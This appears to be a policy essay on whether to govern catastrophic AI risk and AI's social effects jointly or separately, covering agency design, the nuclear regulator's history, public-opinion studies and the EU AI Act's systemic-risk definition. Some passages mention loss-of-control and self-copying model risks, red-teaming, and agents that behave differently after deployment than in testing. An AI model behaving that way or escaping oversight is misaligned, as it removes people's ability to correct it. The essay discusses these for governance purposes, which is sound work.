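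A sceptic could say that the argument would justify covering too much in one framework. Tax evasion, an ageing population and bad schools also weaken the state's ability to handle emergencies, yet no one puts them in an AI law.

Supporters of a single framework reply that the links are much tighter here. The safety institute may have to switch off the same product that the benefits office depends on, and the emergency law grants powers over the same companies whose influence already worries people. Still, governments can manage tight links with specific precautions. A law on public services could require every agency to keep enough trained staff to work without its model, with a test once a year. The law on catastrophic risk could make emergency powers lapse after six months unless parliament renewed them.

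Providing for fallback staff requires only a shared strategy that prompts both ministries to plan for a shutdown. The limit on emergency powers, however, belongs in the text that grants those powers, because if it were in a separate statute, a frightened parliament could override it with an emergency law without much discussion. The interaction argument therefore supports a shared legal text only for that limit, and gives no reason to merge the safety institute with the labour inspectorate.

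### Coverage

*A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two risks that arise when a court uses a predictive system in bail decisions. The first is a capabilities risk, which comes from what the system itself does. If the developer trained it on data that reflect racial bias, its decisions may reinforce that bias. The second is an interaction risk, which comes from how the system affects an institution around it. Judges may come to rely on the system and hand over more of their decisions, until the public loses confidence in the courts. This could happen even if the system were fair. A safety institute that looks for pathogens and runaway models would have no reason to act on this second risk, and an equality regulator might find no individual victim.

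1. An agency acts only on harms within its remit.
2. Laws on AI mostly cover extreme harms or injuries to identifiable people.
3. Some serious harms are neither extreme nor an injury to anyone in particular.
4. Therefore, some public body needs responsibility for the harms that are left over.

The courts' loss of standing is plainly part of societal transformation, so the gap comes from how legislators write laws, not from the two concepts. Allen and colleagues trace this gap to the history of risk regulation. They argue that frameworks like the EU's AI Act drew heavily on rules for research on human subjects, which focus on harm to individuals. They found that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration later reversed, addressed consumers, communities and the economy to some extent but did not address democratic stability.

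They consider this a serious omission because of their framework, power-sharing liberalism. They hold that technology should advance human flourishing, which requires autonomy. Autonomy includes negative liberties, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, which existing laws partly protect. It also includes positive liberties, such as the right to vote, run for office and help shape the rules one lives under. People also need an economic role, because prosperity handed down from above gives them no power. On this view, a court that lets a machine decide for it harms citizens even if every defendant gets the right decision.

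Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, try to fill the gap with seven categories of democratic risk. These range from the exclusion of whole communities from voting or public services to "systemic democratic fragility", in which AI systems interact in ways that destabilise institutions. They also propose a severity score for incidents that combines the judgements of different groups. They concede that the score may miss the erosion of civic trust, which is hard to quantify. An agency responsible for trust in the courts would have the same difficulty measuring it, and so might not know when to act.

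Other worries are even harder to assign because no ministry is responsible for them. For example, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

Research has a similar gap, according to Kapoor and colleagues. They describe one group that expects superintelligence to remove every obstacle and another that treats existing professions and rules as fixed. When the first group says AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, the second answers that clinical trials take years. Neither pays much attention to whether regulators could speed up drug testing without making it less safe. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the polarisation between the groups to the shortage of research on such questions.

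The coverage argument fails for harms outside both categories. If neither the law on catastrophe nor the law on social change covers the court, combining them won't cover it either. Legislators could add a duty to prevent "any other serious harm", but companies would not know what it required of them, and the regulator would in effect choose its own remit.

Allen and colleagues have a better answer, treating the problem as one of organisation. They would leave present harms to existing agencies and add a new agency or coordinating task force for emerging capabilities. This body would license laboratories that expect their models to have new capabilities, set conditions for releasing those models, and help other agencies use the same concepts and standards. For harms to society, regulators would work with specialists in health, labour or education to decide whether to constrain the technology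 or respond in another way. In the bail case, the coordinator might ask the justice ministry to monitor how often judges overrule the system, and repeat the request the following year.

They conclude that the supposed trade-off between present harms and future risks is an organisational problem, not a fundamental philosophical one. That seems to understate the difficulty a little, since agencies compete for the same budget and ministers' time. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026), OpenAI's head of strategic futures writing in a personal capacity, expects AI policy to be made amid one urgent matter after another. The example from October was a wave of critical software vulnerabilities found by frontier models. A body that both licensed frontier laboratories and coordinated everyone else would probably have spent that month on the vulnerabilities and postponed work on judges' reliance on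 software. It might be wiser to put the coordinator in the prime minister's office, separate from licensing.

The argument for governing them together supports coordination rather than a single law. That means a shared strategy and someone with the authority to decide who handles neglected harms. The justice ministry, the equality regulator and the safety institute can keep their own statutes and enforcement powers, so even the body that Allen and colleagues propose is not fully a shared regulator.

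### Legitimacy

1. As long as companies develop frontier models, some risk of catastrophe remains, and somebody has to decide how much is acceptable.
2. Experts can estimate the risk, but their expertise does not tell them how much of it is worth accepting, or for whose benefit.
3. In a democracy, that decision belongs to citizens and the people they elect.
4. The same decision affects how quickly work and public life change.
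5. Therefore, democratic institutions should decide on both concerns together.

Suppose a developer can release a model now or spend another year on safeguards. Waiting would make the model less likely to help someone build a weapon. It would also delay a cancer drug and give trainee accountants another year to find work. Specialists might estimate each effect well and still be unable to say whether the delay was worth it.

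Schneier and Sanders cite an October 2026 survey in which 84% of voters said AI threatened American workers, and 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation. These figures show that Americans want their government to be involved, but they don't measure how much risk voters would accept in return for the benefits.

In late November 2026, a quarrel among AI leaders tested the second and third premises. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed sources who described a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, though he had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they decided worse.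 Proponents of handing over decisions compare it to self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, and that people should likewise step back wherever AI does better.

If this reasoning worked for every decision, the second premise would be false, because measurement would settle who should decide. It works for cars because nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better. It works much less well for the economy Amodei imagined in a 2024 essay, where AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in people. No trial could show that an AI divides income better than a parliament, because people disagree about what a good division is.

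Rivals responded by publicly supporting human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said that people should have agency over the future. Ball had given a lecture on the subject at Harvard in October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share an expectation that AI will take over the direction of society, and that they expect this because they consider it inevitable rather than desirable.

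Amodei called the suggestion that people should surrender their free will "absurd". Castro reports that he wanted democratic institutions to keep authority over AI, and argued that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he distinguished between governing and completing tasks. He called letting AI govern "a terrible idea", but had a "mixed" view of letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

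Amodei, Altman and Wang therefore all endorsed something close to the third premise. Their endorsement is weak evidence that the premise is true, or even that they believe it, because their companies face a public backlash and have good commercial reasons to praise human control. Amodei accused rival executives of this kind of positioning.

The line between tasks and government is also hard to maintain. Deciding one benefit claim is a task, but an AI system that decides all of them carries out a large part of social policy. A more useful test may be whether people can reverse the decision to delegate. Voters who let an AI run the traffic lights can change their minds at the next election, but they can't do so after a loss of control, or after the slower loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. Either would remove later voters' power to decide, which gives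 a democracy a reason to guard against both.

The dispute also gave some support to the fourth premise. Amodei said two limits might be necessary, one on using AI too autonomously to build the next AI systems and another on deployments that put people out of work faster than they can adapt. The first mainly concerns catastrophe and the second concerns work, but both limit the pace of the same technology.

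None of this settled who should set the limits. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want AI laboratories to agree on limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. That might make AI safer, but an agreement among companies is not a democratic decision. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for building machines to replace people, and that nobody would if asked. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly, a body of ordinary people who study and deliberate on a question. Its members would reflect humanity's diversity, and it would be independent of both the laboratories and national governments. This would help with a problem that national votes cannot solve, since one country's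 choice exposes people elsewhere to the risk. But the assembly would have no army or courts to enforce its decisions, so it would depend on governments and companies to comply.

One can accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion. Democracies often let expert agencies decide how safe a reactor or a medicine must be, and those decisions are legitimate because elected legislators created the agencies and can change their instructions. Under Kornbluh's plan for AI, which follows this model, Congress would write specific duties and deadlines into law, an expert agency would have a mandate for safety and security, and citizens could sue to enforce the rules. Kornbluh also cites a framework from Senator Mark Kelly that would give government experts six months to define hazard levels and the safeguards for each. A law like this could be entirely democratic even if it didn't mention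 jobs.

Sahoo and Chhawacharia would object to giving experts so much influence, which they call "expertocracy". They argue that affected communities know things about harm that audits miss. They propose public consultation for low-risk uses of AI, citizen panels for medium-risk uses, and binding agreement among several groups, each with a possible veto, for high-risk uses. They acknowledge having no clear method for choosing who represents a community. Their plan would also take six years to go from pilot projects to comprehensive coverage, a long time when developers replace their best models within months.

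Kornbluh's approach is probably more workable, but it does not refute the fourth premise. A legislature that sets the pace of AI by considering only weapons and runaway systems also decides, without discussing it, how long workers have to adapt. The remedy is a public debate on a shared strategy that sets how much risk the country will accept and how fast it will let work change. After that debate, the legislature could pass two laws with different thresholds and enforcers, as Varland did, and both would be legitimate.

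## The case for governing them separately

People who want separate governance oppose a single duty for everyone, a single agency or a single statute, but they rarely object to a government thinking about both concerns at once. Some also fear that the more vivid concern will take up the time officials have for the other.

### Different evidence and thresholds

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can keep a company's books. A safety institute can spend a month trying to make it explain how to produce a pathogen, and whether the release goes ahead can depend on the results. The labour ministry can't learn from any of these tests how many trainees accountancy firms will stop hiring, because that depends on the model's price, whether cheaper bookkeeping attracts new customers, and what rival firms and unions do. The same model could end traineeships in one country and barely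 affect them in another.

1. Tests before release can show whether a model has a dangerous ability.
2. A model's effects on wages, elections and public offices depend on how people use it, so they appear only in use.
3. A legal threshold works only if a regulator can tell at the time whether someone has crossed it.
4. Therefore, the two concerns need different thresholds, and a single duty would work badly for at least one of them.

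This is an argument against the tightest level of joining, a shared duty with one threshold.

Safety and ethics researchers gather evidence differently. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls the empirical standards of the two fields "almost entirely disjoint". Safety researchers rely on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous. Ethics researchers audit systems together with the people and institutions around them, often looking for bias. Roytburg and Miller regret this division and propose shared benchmarks. One such benchmark might require a model to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards while also treating different groups fairly. That could work because unfair treatment often shows up in a model's answers, but the same approach would miss social effects such as youth unemployment,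 which don't show up there.

But the contrast is less sharp than the premises suggest. Tests before release miss much of the catastrophic risk, since an agent that behaves well in a closed environment may behave differently once a customer connects it to a payment account. Researchers can also measure some social effects early. A school considering an AI tutor could look at the experiment in which such a tutor harmed students' exam results.

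A defender of separation can grant both points and argue that late evidence is a bigger problem for catastrophic risk. Nobody can recall a released pathogen, so a rule against catastrophe has to apply before release, often on limited evidence. A school that dislikes its results can drop the tutor next term, and a rule about hiring can usually wait for data. Waiting is riskier when a change is hard to undo, as when a benefits office loses everyone who can calculate a payment. The data may not settle much either. The Bank of Korea had four years of employment figures and still could not separate AI's effect from other changes. Even Varland's rule for employers who replace more than fifty workers with AI would require someone to decide why each worker left.

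Legislators could try to avoid the problem with a broad duty to "assess and reduce serious risks", leaving the details to guidance, but they would still have to say who owes it. A threshold based on computing power would place the duty on a few developers, who can do something about pathogens but very little about hiring at other firms. If the threshold were the number of workers replaced, the duty would fall on accountancy firms, which do not know how to test for pathogens. The argument is most convincing here, because the people who can prevent one harm are often different from the people who can prevent the other, and better measurement would not change that.

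Catastrophic risk and social change could still share a statute that sets a separate threshold for each, or a regulator that employs both virologists and labour economists.

### Agencies with more than one goal

An agency that employed both virologists and economists might not use them equally well. Economists have a model of this problem, developed from a dispute about teachers' pay.

Teachers who are paid a bonus for good test scores may work harder at teaching the basic skills tested and neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and clear speech. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses this example to introduce a model in which an agent, such as an employee, does several tasks for a principal, such as an employer. The principal pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. The agent then decides how much effort to make and how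 to divide it among the tasks.

In the main version of the model, the agent's attention is limited, so effort on one task makes effort on the others harder. Agents also do a certain amount of work without a bonus, since they may enjoy it up to a point. Within that amount, they don't mind which task they do, so they follow the principal's wishes.

Suppose an AI agency has ten staff and two tasks. It tests models, and parliament can count the tests. It also watches for slow changes in workplaces and public offices, but parliament cannot tell how well it does that. Suppose also that the value to the public is the effort on one task multiplied by the effort on the other, so neither is worth anything alone, and that a reward for tests, such as a larger budget, makes staff work a fifth harder.

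| Arrangement | Effort on tests | Effort on watching | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency, no reward | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| One agency, reward for tests | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Two agencies, reward only for the testing agency | 6 | 5 | 30 |

With no reward, the staff divide their time as parliament asks. With a reward for tests, they work harder but produce nothing of value, because they all switch to testing. Splitting them into two agencies of five works best, because the testers respond to the reward while the watchers, who have no tests to run, keep watching.

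Multiplying the two efforts makes the loss larger than usual, but Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the basic point for any job with an essential part that is unmeasured. In their example, a builder renovates a house, and the owner can measure punctuality but not care. If a careless job is worthless, the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time.

Where the unmeasured task matters but is not essential, a small reward may be right. Let *B*₁ be the value of one more hour of testing, *B*₂ the value of one more hour of watching, and *k* the hours of watching lost for each extra hour of testing. The best reward for testing rises and falls with

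*B*₁ − *kB*₂.

If an hour of testing is worth 3, an hour of watching is worth 4 and *k* is a half, the result is 3 − 2 = 1, which justifies a modest reward. If *k* is 1, the result is 3 − 4 = −1, and parliament would do better to discourage testing, even though it is useful. Any reward should be smaller if the measure is unreliable and the agent dislikes risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also ask how a principal should divide many small tasks between two agents. They find that each task should be given to only one agent, with one agent getting the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other getting those that are hardest to measure.

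*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) applies the model to US federal agencies. Congress uses cruder incentives than performance pay: agency heads who disappoint it may face hostile hearings, budget cuts or a smaller jurisdiction. Biber predicts that agencies will neglect goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more easily measured ones. This can happen even if an agency's staff want exactly what Congress wants and industry has not captured the agency. Some goals are hard to measure for technical reasons, such as protecting a rare species that is difficult to find and count. Others are hard to measure because people disagree about what counts as success, as they often do on questions about power and public life.

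Applied to AI, the argument concerns a shared regulator:

1. When two goals compete for an agency's staff, the agency tends to neglect the one that is harder to measure.
2. Preventing catastrophe and managing social change would compete in this way.
3. Separate agencies could each concentrate on one goal.
4. Therefore, the two concerns should have separate regulators.

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) faced such a conflict for two decades. A 1954 law that made commercial nuclear power possible required the AEC both to encourage the industry and to keep it safe. The AEC also developed and tested nuclear weapons. *Containing the Atom*, an official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), records that regulation got less of the AEC's attention and resources than weapons and promotion did. This is roughly what the model would predict, since anyone can count new power stations,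 but not the accidents that safety rules prevented.

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, a growing number of critics in the 1960s said that the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, the siting of plants and the environment. By 1974 supporters of nuclear power agreed with its critics that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies. President Ford signed the law dividing the AEC on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*), and both successors opened on 19 January 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and development.

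However, Congress was separating promotion from regulation. The closest parallel in AI would be to take safety testing away from a ministry that is trying to attract AI companies. The split is weaker evidence on whether to govern the risk of AI-assisted pathogens separately from AI's effects on jobs. The NRC handled both slow and sudden dangers. It set limits on long-term exposure to low levels of radiation, whose effects scientists disputed, and tried to prevent major reactor accidents and the theft of nuclear material by terrorists. But all these dangers come from radioactive material, so the NRC's staff had more expertise in common than virologists and labour economists would.

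Specialisation did not prevent the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from neglecting parts of reactor safety. In March 1979, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, though without a major release of dangerous radiation. It was only after this accident that the NRC put much greater emphasis on training operators and on severe accidents that begin with small equipment failures.

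The second premise is also weak because it is not obvious which AI concern a joint agency would neglect. Each concern includes some work that is easy to measure and some that isn't. Tests of models and lost jobs are easy to count, but it is hard to measure how many pandemics were prevented or what share of job losses is due to AI. If parliament followed Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice literally, it would have one agency do routine tests of models and inspections of employers, and another look for unfamiliar dangers and subtle changes in public life. Nobody seems to want this arrangement, and it would probably waste a lot of expertise.

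Biber discusses splitting agencies as one remedy among several, but cautions that some goals are too closely connected to separate. It would be "just plain silly", Biber writes, to have different agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same piece of land. They would have to coordinate constantly, and if Congress created another agency to coordinate them, that agency would again have all the conflicting goals. The work of separate AI regulators would sometimes overlap in the same way. A safety institute and a labour inspectorate might both want records from the same developer, and one might order changes to a product that the other had just approved.

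Another remedy is to let one agency check another. Under the US Endangered Species Act, federal agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service so that their projects don't drive species to extinction, and outsiders can sue to enforce the rule. Biber thinks such powers can force an agency to take a neglected goal seriously, but that the litigation is expensive. For AI, a government might give a labour inspectorate the right to comment on a safety institute's decisions, which would be cheaper but weaker.

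The multitask argument is therefore a good reason for a joint regulator to protect the budget and staff of work that is harder to measure. It is a reasonable but not overwhelming argument for having two regulators, and it does not address whether they should enforce the same statute.

### Wide agreement and ordinary politics

In Varland's parliament, 70 of the 100 members want to test whether AI models can help people make pathogens, 52 want employers to pay to retrain workers, and 45 want both. If members vote for a joint bill only when they want both halves, it fails by 45 votes to 55, while two separate bills would both pass.

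1. Almost everyone wants to prevent mass death, whatever their politics.
2. People disagree about how to distribute work, wealth and power, and elections change which side prevails.
3. A joint law exposes each half to the opponents of the other.
4. Therefore, rules against catastrophe are more likely to pass and to last if they have a law of their own.

This is the main argument against a shared legal text. It also applies to other kinds of package, such as the September 2026 Senate draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws.

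Bargaining could change the vote. Of the 25 members who want only the tests, six might accept the retraining levy in order to get them, and the joint bill would then pass with 51 votes. Bargaining matters even more when one half of the bill could never pass alone. If only 40 members wanted the levy, people worried about workers would have good reason to insist on a joint bill, which people worried about pathogens would have equally good reason to refuse.

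The claim that a separate law on catastrophic risk would last longer is weaker than the claim that it would pass more easily. If one law covered both subjects, a new majority could repeal its retraining levy and keep its chapter on pathogens. The risk to that chapter would be greater if one agency enforced the whole law and the new majority cut the agency's entire budget to punish it for the levy, but a separate regulator or a protected budget would address that without a separate law.

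People also agree less about mass death than the first premise implies. Nearly everyone wants to prevent it, but many people doubt that AI will cause it, or disagree about how. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey that asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One replied that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all". Another thought the biggest risk was that people would rule catastrophe out as impossible. A third was more worried about corporations using AI unethically, and a fourth said people wrongly assumed that catastrophe would come from rogue AI when it could come from slow structural harms. The fourth expert would presumably want the law on catastrophe to cover part of societal transformation.

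The larger study by Saeri and colleagues also found no consensus among experts on their top concerns. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth in rated severity. The experts' priorities evidently depended on more than how bad each risk might be.

Members of the public may be even less inclined to put catastrophe first. In a survey of 4,800 Americans, Hoes and Gilardi found that people considered existential outcomes clearly less likely than immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Respondents rated the impact of the two about the same. This is odd, because existential outcomes include extinction, and it suggests that few respondents had thought hard about the question.

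*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns about extinction have failed to produce sustained public pressure because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives. It argues that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people to check this. If this is right, a law against catastrophe may need public pressure that comes from worries about work.

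Supporters of a separate law on catastrophic risk can answer that it doesn't need much public enthusiasm. Testing AI models for pathogen risks would cost most voters nothing, so it may be enough that few people object. But the developers who would pay for the tests might object, and they can afford good lobbyists. A legislator facing that opposition would want the support of workers, such as bookkeepers, who are protesting job losses from AI.

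Whether a measure has broad support also doesn't always depend on which of the two concerns it addresses. A right to have a human official reconsider a refused benefit might pass almost unanimously, while a safety plan to license only three frontier developers would start a fight about wealth and power. Legislators worried about losing a popular measure should keep it separate from unpopular ones, whichever concern each addresses.

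### Scarce attention

1. Ministers, legislators and research funders have limited time and money.
2. Attention to either concern takes some of this away from the other.
3. In a joint framework, the more dramatic or urgent concern will take most of it.
4. Therefore, separate governance would protect whichever concern would otherwise lose.

Unlike the other arguments, this one can count against all four levels of joining, including a shared strategy. People on each side believe their own concern would lose out to the other.

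*Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI posed risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, members of Britain's House of Lords thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from cyberattacks, disinformation and child abuse material. But they also said that catastrophe could not be ruled out and that early-warning indicators were lacking. The article adds that neither side of this debate adequately accounts for harm in poorer countries, citing misinformation in Kenya that predates today's language models.

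*Big bang, low bar* describes the same quarrel from the other side, in which critics try to dismiss existential risk or push it into the distant future. People worried about catastrophe can point to the international AI summits, which began with a focus on safety in 2023 and later widened their agendas. They can also point out that funders may be tempted to prefer harms they can count.

It is easier to claim that one subject distracts from another than to show it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms into steps. Critics say, for example, that such talk increases hype and investment in AI. They must show that the increase happened, that the talk caused it, and that it drew effort away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the talk caused it. ChatGPT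 may have attracted the investment, and rapid development may then have made more people worry about existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues take more seriously the possibility that technology executives distract from present harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves. But executives can do this without mentioning extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi tested a version of the claim on the public. They recruited 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June. They balanced each sample for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice. Each participant outside the control group saw five headlines with opening sentences, all on one theme, such as existential threats. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the results.

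Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The third study repeated the main measures from the first two, which makes it a replication by the same team. The effects of the existential headlines were small:

| Rating | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
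| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42, just short of significance after correction | +0.11, not significant |

Only the last row shows any sign of distraction, and the second row is weak evidence that the two worries reinforce each other. The third study could have missed a very small effect, but its reported P value implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42. Large distraction effects are therefore unlikely among Americans who have just read a few headlines.

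A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further and concludes from these results that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That conclusion is premature. People can worry about two things without taking time from either, but a committee that spends a morning on pathogens can't spend the same morning on retraining. The experiments also used a single brief exposure, whereas critics complain about years of news coverage and lobbying. The surveys asked about petitions and policies too, but the test of distraction used ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

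*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the experiments do not settle the effects on agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It discusses these effects alongside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented social, economic and environmental harms. A proper test of these effects would compare hearings, staff and budgets before and after a government took up catastrophic risk, preferably in several countries.

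Nuclear regulation offers slight evidence that public attention and official effort can differ. According to the NRC, reactor safety got most of the public attention in the agency's early years, but the agency also devoted substantial resources to waste, theft and medical uses of radiation.

Researchers' time is scarce as well. If separate groups of people worked on safety and ethics, as the Future of Life Institute suggested in 2018, more work on one need not mean less on the other. Roytburg and Miller provide some evidence on this. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then looked at who had written papers together. Only 9.5% of the selected papers contained keywords from both fields.

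Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations took place within one field or the other. They also give separate figures of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. But of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields. The three collaboration figures are exactly consistent with each other if the calculation leaves out every collaboration involving someone from this mixed group. The 83.1% would then describe only specialists, and the overlap between the fields would be much larger than it suggests. Keywords are a rough guide, though, since using a word from the other field doesn't make someone an expert in it.

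Safety and ethics researchers do seem to work separately. Roytburg and Miller found that chains of co-authors up to five steps long connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. They also stress how much the connections depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of that dependence comes from the general shape of the network.

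Because the mixed group is large, the two subjects plausibly compete for some of researchers' time, but co-authorship data can't show whether a grant for one reduced work on the other. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. They also think the divide has already reached policy, with international safety reports neglecting bias and UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics neglecting catastrophe, though the 2026 safety report does at least cover employment. If Roytburg and Miller are right, two agencies with separate staff and conferences could widen the gap.

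Separation would not create more legislative time. Two bills would still have to wait for the same committee, and the second may never reach a vote. A shared strategy could reserve time for both, and separate budgets would keep an emergency in one area from drawing money from the other. Varland's parliament, for example, could fix the funds for its safety institute and its labour inspectorate five years ahead.

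## The European Union: one law and a disputed list of risks

The European Union has one law, while Varland has two. The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in all 27 member states. It covers both software that ranks job applicants and models that might help someone build a weapon. Article 1, as reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) collection of AI laws, gives the whole Act the single purpose of promoting trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy.

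Under this common purpose, the Act has different rules for different people:

- Nobody may use AI for a short list of banned practices. For example, employers may not use it to read workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.
- Companies that build AI for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, marking exams or deciding who gets benefits, must manage the risks, check their data for bias and make sure that a person can oversee the system. Organisations that use such systems have lighter duties.
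- Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", even before anyone has decided what to use the models for.

A benefits office that lets a model decide its cases would therefore need officials who can oversee the model. The Act sets no duties about job losses, so it would not require an accountancy firm that stops hiring trainees to do anything for them.

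Of the four levels, the EU shares a strategy and a legal text. It shares a regulator only in part, since the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models while national authorities supervise most high-risk uses. Most duties are separate, as in Varland, but Article 55 is an exception. It obliges developers of the most capable models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. On paper, this is a shared duty with a single threshold, and the risks it covers may concern pathogens or democracy. This kind of joining should work worst if the two concerns really need different thresholds.

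Under Article 51, a model is presumed to qualify as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The developer's obligations then depend on what "systemic risk" means.

### Three conditions in one sentence

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official page of the Act's definitions, defines the term with three conditions, and a risk has to meet all of them.

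The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises whenever a laboratory releases a more capable model. Most of the later disagreement came from the phrase "specific to". On a strict reading, it could mean that only the most advanced models pose the risk. On a looser reading, it could mean that the risk grows out of what advanced models can do, even if weaker ones pose a milder version of it. Detailed help with a pathogen could fit both readings. Marking down job applicants with foreign names doesn't fit the strict reading, because much simpler software has done the same, but it might fit the looser one.

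The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition refers to a market because the EU passed the Act largely under its power to regulate trade between member states. "Society as a whole" is broad enough to cover almost any part of societal transformation, including the loss of entry-level work or of public confidence in the courts.

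Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build products on it to the people who use them. If 400 recruitment tools run on one biased model, all of them may inherit the bias.

The second condition lets in nearly every social harm, and the first may throw most of them out again.

Recitals are introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret an EU law, though they create no duties themselves. The European Commission's *Recital 110* gives examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, effects on democratic processes and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also lists concerns from international discussions, including weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, harmful bias, disinformation and loss of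 privacy. It adds that systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

The legislators plainly had both concerns in mind. The recital also supports the looser reading of "specific to", because bias would rarely qualify under the strict one and there would be little point in mentioning it. But a recital cannot remove the condition from the article.

### From six compulsory risks to four

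None of this specifies which tests a developer should run, so the Act called for a Code of Practice. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, who worked on reducing risks, and Rishi Bommasani, who worked on transparency. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records that hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society took part, and that the drafters received 354 responses to their first draft and 336 to their second.

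Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must satisfy Article 55 in some other way. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of complying with the Act, according to the Code's own text as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

The drafters kept changing which risks every signatory had to treat as systemic:

| Version | Compulsory risks | Other social risks |
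|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories may add them |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; loss of human oversight; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Signatories must consider a further list |
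| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | An optional list |
| Final version, July 2025 | The same four | Signatories must consider a wide range and decide which are systemic |

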